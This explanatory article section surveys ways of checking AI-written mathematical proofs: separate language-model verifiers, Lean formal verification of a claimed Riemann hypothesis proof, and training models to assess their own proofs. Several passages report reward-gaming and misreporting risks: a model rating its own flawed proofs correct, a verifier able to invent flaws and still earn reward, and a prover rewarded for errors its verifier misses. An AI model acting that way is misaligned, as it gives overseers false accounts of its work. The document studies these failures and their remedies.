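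Separating the check also seems to be a better use of computation than reasoning for longer. On 30 olympiad-level problems, Aletheia scored 93%, higher than the same base model in Google's Deep Think mode at every amount of computation the researchers tried. On 13 other problems, Deep Think solved only 8 while using about twice as much computation, but this comparison favours Aletheia because the problems were ones it had already solved.

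The verifier still let many flawed proofs through. In December 2025, the researchers ran Aletheia on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. It returned 212 solutions, and mathematicians could give a clear verdict on 200:

| Verdict | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 (68.5%) |
| Valid, but for a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend | 50 (25.0%) |
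| Valid for the intended problem | 13 (6.5%) |

The system could solve few of these problems, so even a fairly good verifier would receive far more bad proofs than good ones. Retrying until the verifier accepts a proof increases the risk of accepting a flawed one. If a verifier wrongly accepts 5% of flawed proofs and the system makes ten independent attempts at a problem it can't solve, there is about a 40% chance that the verifier accepts at least one flawed proof. The flawed proofs it accepts are the ones whose errors it is worst at detecting.

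Results were better in February 2026, when Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia twice, with newer models, on ten research problems whose solutions were not yet public. Each run returned solutions to six problems and nothing for the other four. Experts accepted nine of the twelve solutions by majority verdict. The verifier had passed the other three, although one was critically flawed, one was inadequate and one was based on a misreading of the problem.

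Some systems separate writing a proof from checking it. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) cites a pipeline of checking and revising with which Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, far more than they solved without it. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for open problems, reports that a prover and a verifier produced circular reasoning when they shared a context, so the system separates them. After this change, the verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts agreed that all 17 were correct. With so few accepted proofs, the true share of bad ones among those it accepts could still be as high as about 16%. The result also doesn't show how many good proofs the verifier rejected.

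*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. The researchers had trained the verifier on proofs that experts scored as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed).

A verifier trained this way could earn the full reward for scoring a bad proof correctly even if it made up the flaws it named. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model to check whether those flaws were real. This raised the average quality of the verifier's criticism from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its scores remained as accurate as before.

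At full scale, the checking takes a lot of computation. For each hard problem, the system began with 64 proofs and assessed each one 64 times, which made 4,096 assessments before any revision. It then revised the best proofs until one passed all 64 assessments, for up to 16 rounds. Experts graded the proofs and found that the system had solved five of the six 2025 olympiad problems. They gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

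### Proofs that a program can check

Some systems accept each intermediate claim once a language model has reviewed it. *Turing Agent* (2026) distinguishes this from formal proof checking, in which a program tests every step against fixed rules. In Lean, a programming language for writing such proofs, a component called the kernel does the final check. It accepts a step only if the rules of logic allow it, however convincing the surrounding text is.

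On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that is closely tied to the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to check by reading. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the community confirmed four things within a day:

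- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles without errors.
- The code proves exactly that statement.
- Several independent checkers accept the proof.

The last test guards against a bug in Lean itself. A single faulty kernel could accept a false step, but separately written programs in different languages are unlikely to share the same bug. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules of the proof passed Lean's kernel and that its main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independent kernel written in Rust accepted the whole proof in less than 28 minutes. Sutherland used an AI agent, Claude Code, to run these checks, but the results came from fixed programs rather than the agent's own judgment.

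This check is much more independent than one by any language model. Claude may have made thousands of mistakes on the way to the proof, but whether it noticed them doesn't matter, because the check would have rejected any false step.

However, a proof checker can't check whether a formal statement matches what people meant. If a formal version of the mug problem wrongly assumes a stock of 38 mugs, Lean will accept a proof that selling half of them at $4 each brings in $76. A badly written statement could also be trivially true, such as a claim about every zero whose position is both above 1 and below 0, because no number is both.

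People therefore had to check the statement of the Riemann hypothesis themselves. It helped that *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the statement more than a year before the proof, as part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Alpöge's release also includes three statements about a wider family of functions. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through these clause by clause and finds that in two of them a strict inequality excludes zeros that would otherwise make the claim false.

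The Erdős results show that this danger is real. Of the 63 valid solutions Aletheia returned, 50 answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask. If someone had translated the same misreadings into Lean, the proof checker would have accepted all 50 solutions.

A formal proof may also leave people without an explanation. Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the checks establish the result but don't explain the proof. Most reasoning, such as a medical judgement or a reading of a contract, has no agreed formal version to check.

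### Training the check into the pass

The alternative is to train the writing model to check its own work better. An early method, Google DeepMind's SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning in two stages. As von Recum and colleagues describe it, SCoRe trains a model to correct its first attempt in a second one. The second attempt comes in a new turn, so the method improves correction between attempts more directly than correction within a single attempt. A later method, S²R, rewards a model both for verifying its work and for correcting it.

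DeepSeekMath-V2 goes further by putting the assessment in the same output as the proof. Its reward has two parts:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-score × quality of the self-criticism)

The separate verifier supplies the proof score and also judges the self-criticism. The formula gives these rewards in the extreme cases:

| The proof | The model's own assessment | Reward |
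|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete, with a sound analysis | 1.00 |
| Complete | Fatally flawed | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed, with the real reasons | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Complete | 0 |

The model gets a lower reward for claiming that a flawed proof is correct than for admitting the flaw, and it gets the highest reward for finding and fixing the flaw before it finishes. Unlike Tsui's training on correction traces, this method bases the reward on whether the model's criticism is right.

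The training seems to have worked. When the model chose the best of 32 attempts by its own scores, the verifier rated the chosen proofs much higher than average. On problems it could not solve, the model usually identified the real flaws. The same trained model did all the writing and checking for the highest competition scores. Training and a fresh context closed much of the original gap, so the gap did not come from a need for two different networks.

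A model that checks itself as it writes can fix an error before anything depends on it. It needs no formal statement, second model or software to delete text, and it can check its answers to everyday questions that nobody will send to a verifier. But it can run out of tokens before it fixes every error. Shao and colleagues found that on hard problems, their model often identified its proof as invalid but could not repair every flaw within its limit of 128,000 tokens. They had to restart it with its previous proof and criticism in the prompt.

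Training a model against a verifier can also reinforce errors that the verifier misses. In the last two rounds of DeepSeek's training, automatic checks replaced human labels entirely. If those checks miss a certain kind of error, the model that writes the proofs is rewarded for making it. Shao and colleagues found that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, so this may have been a small problem in their case. Even so, a model's agreement with the verifier it was trained against is weak evidence that a proof is right. A proof checker, an expert or a model with different training provides a more independent test.
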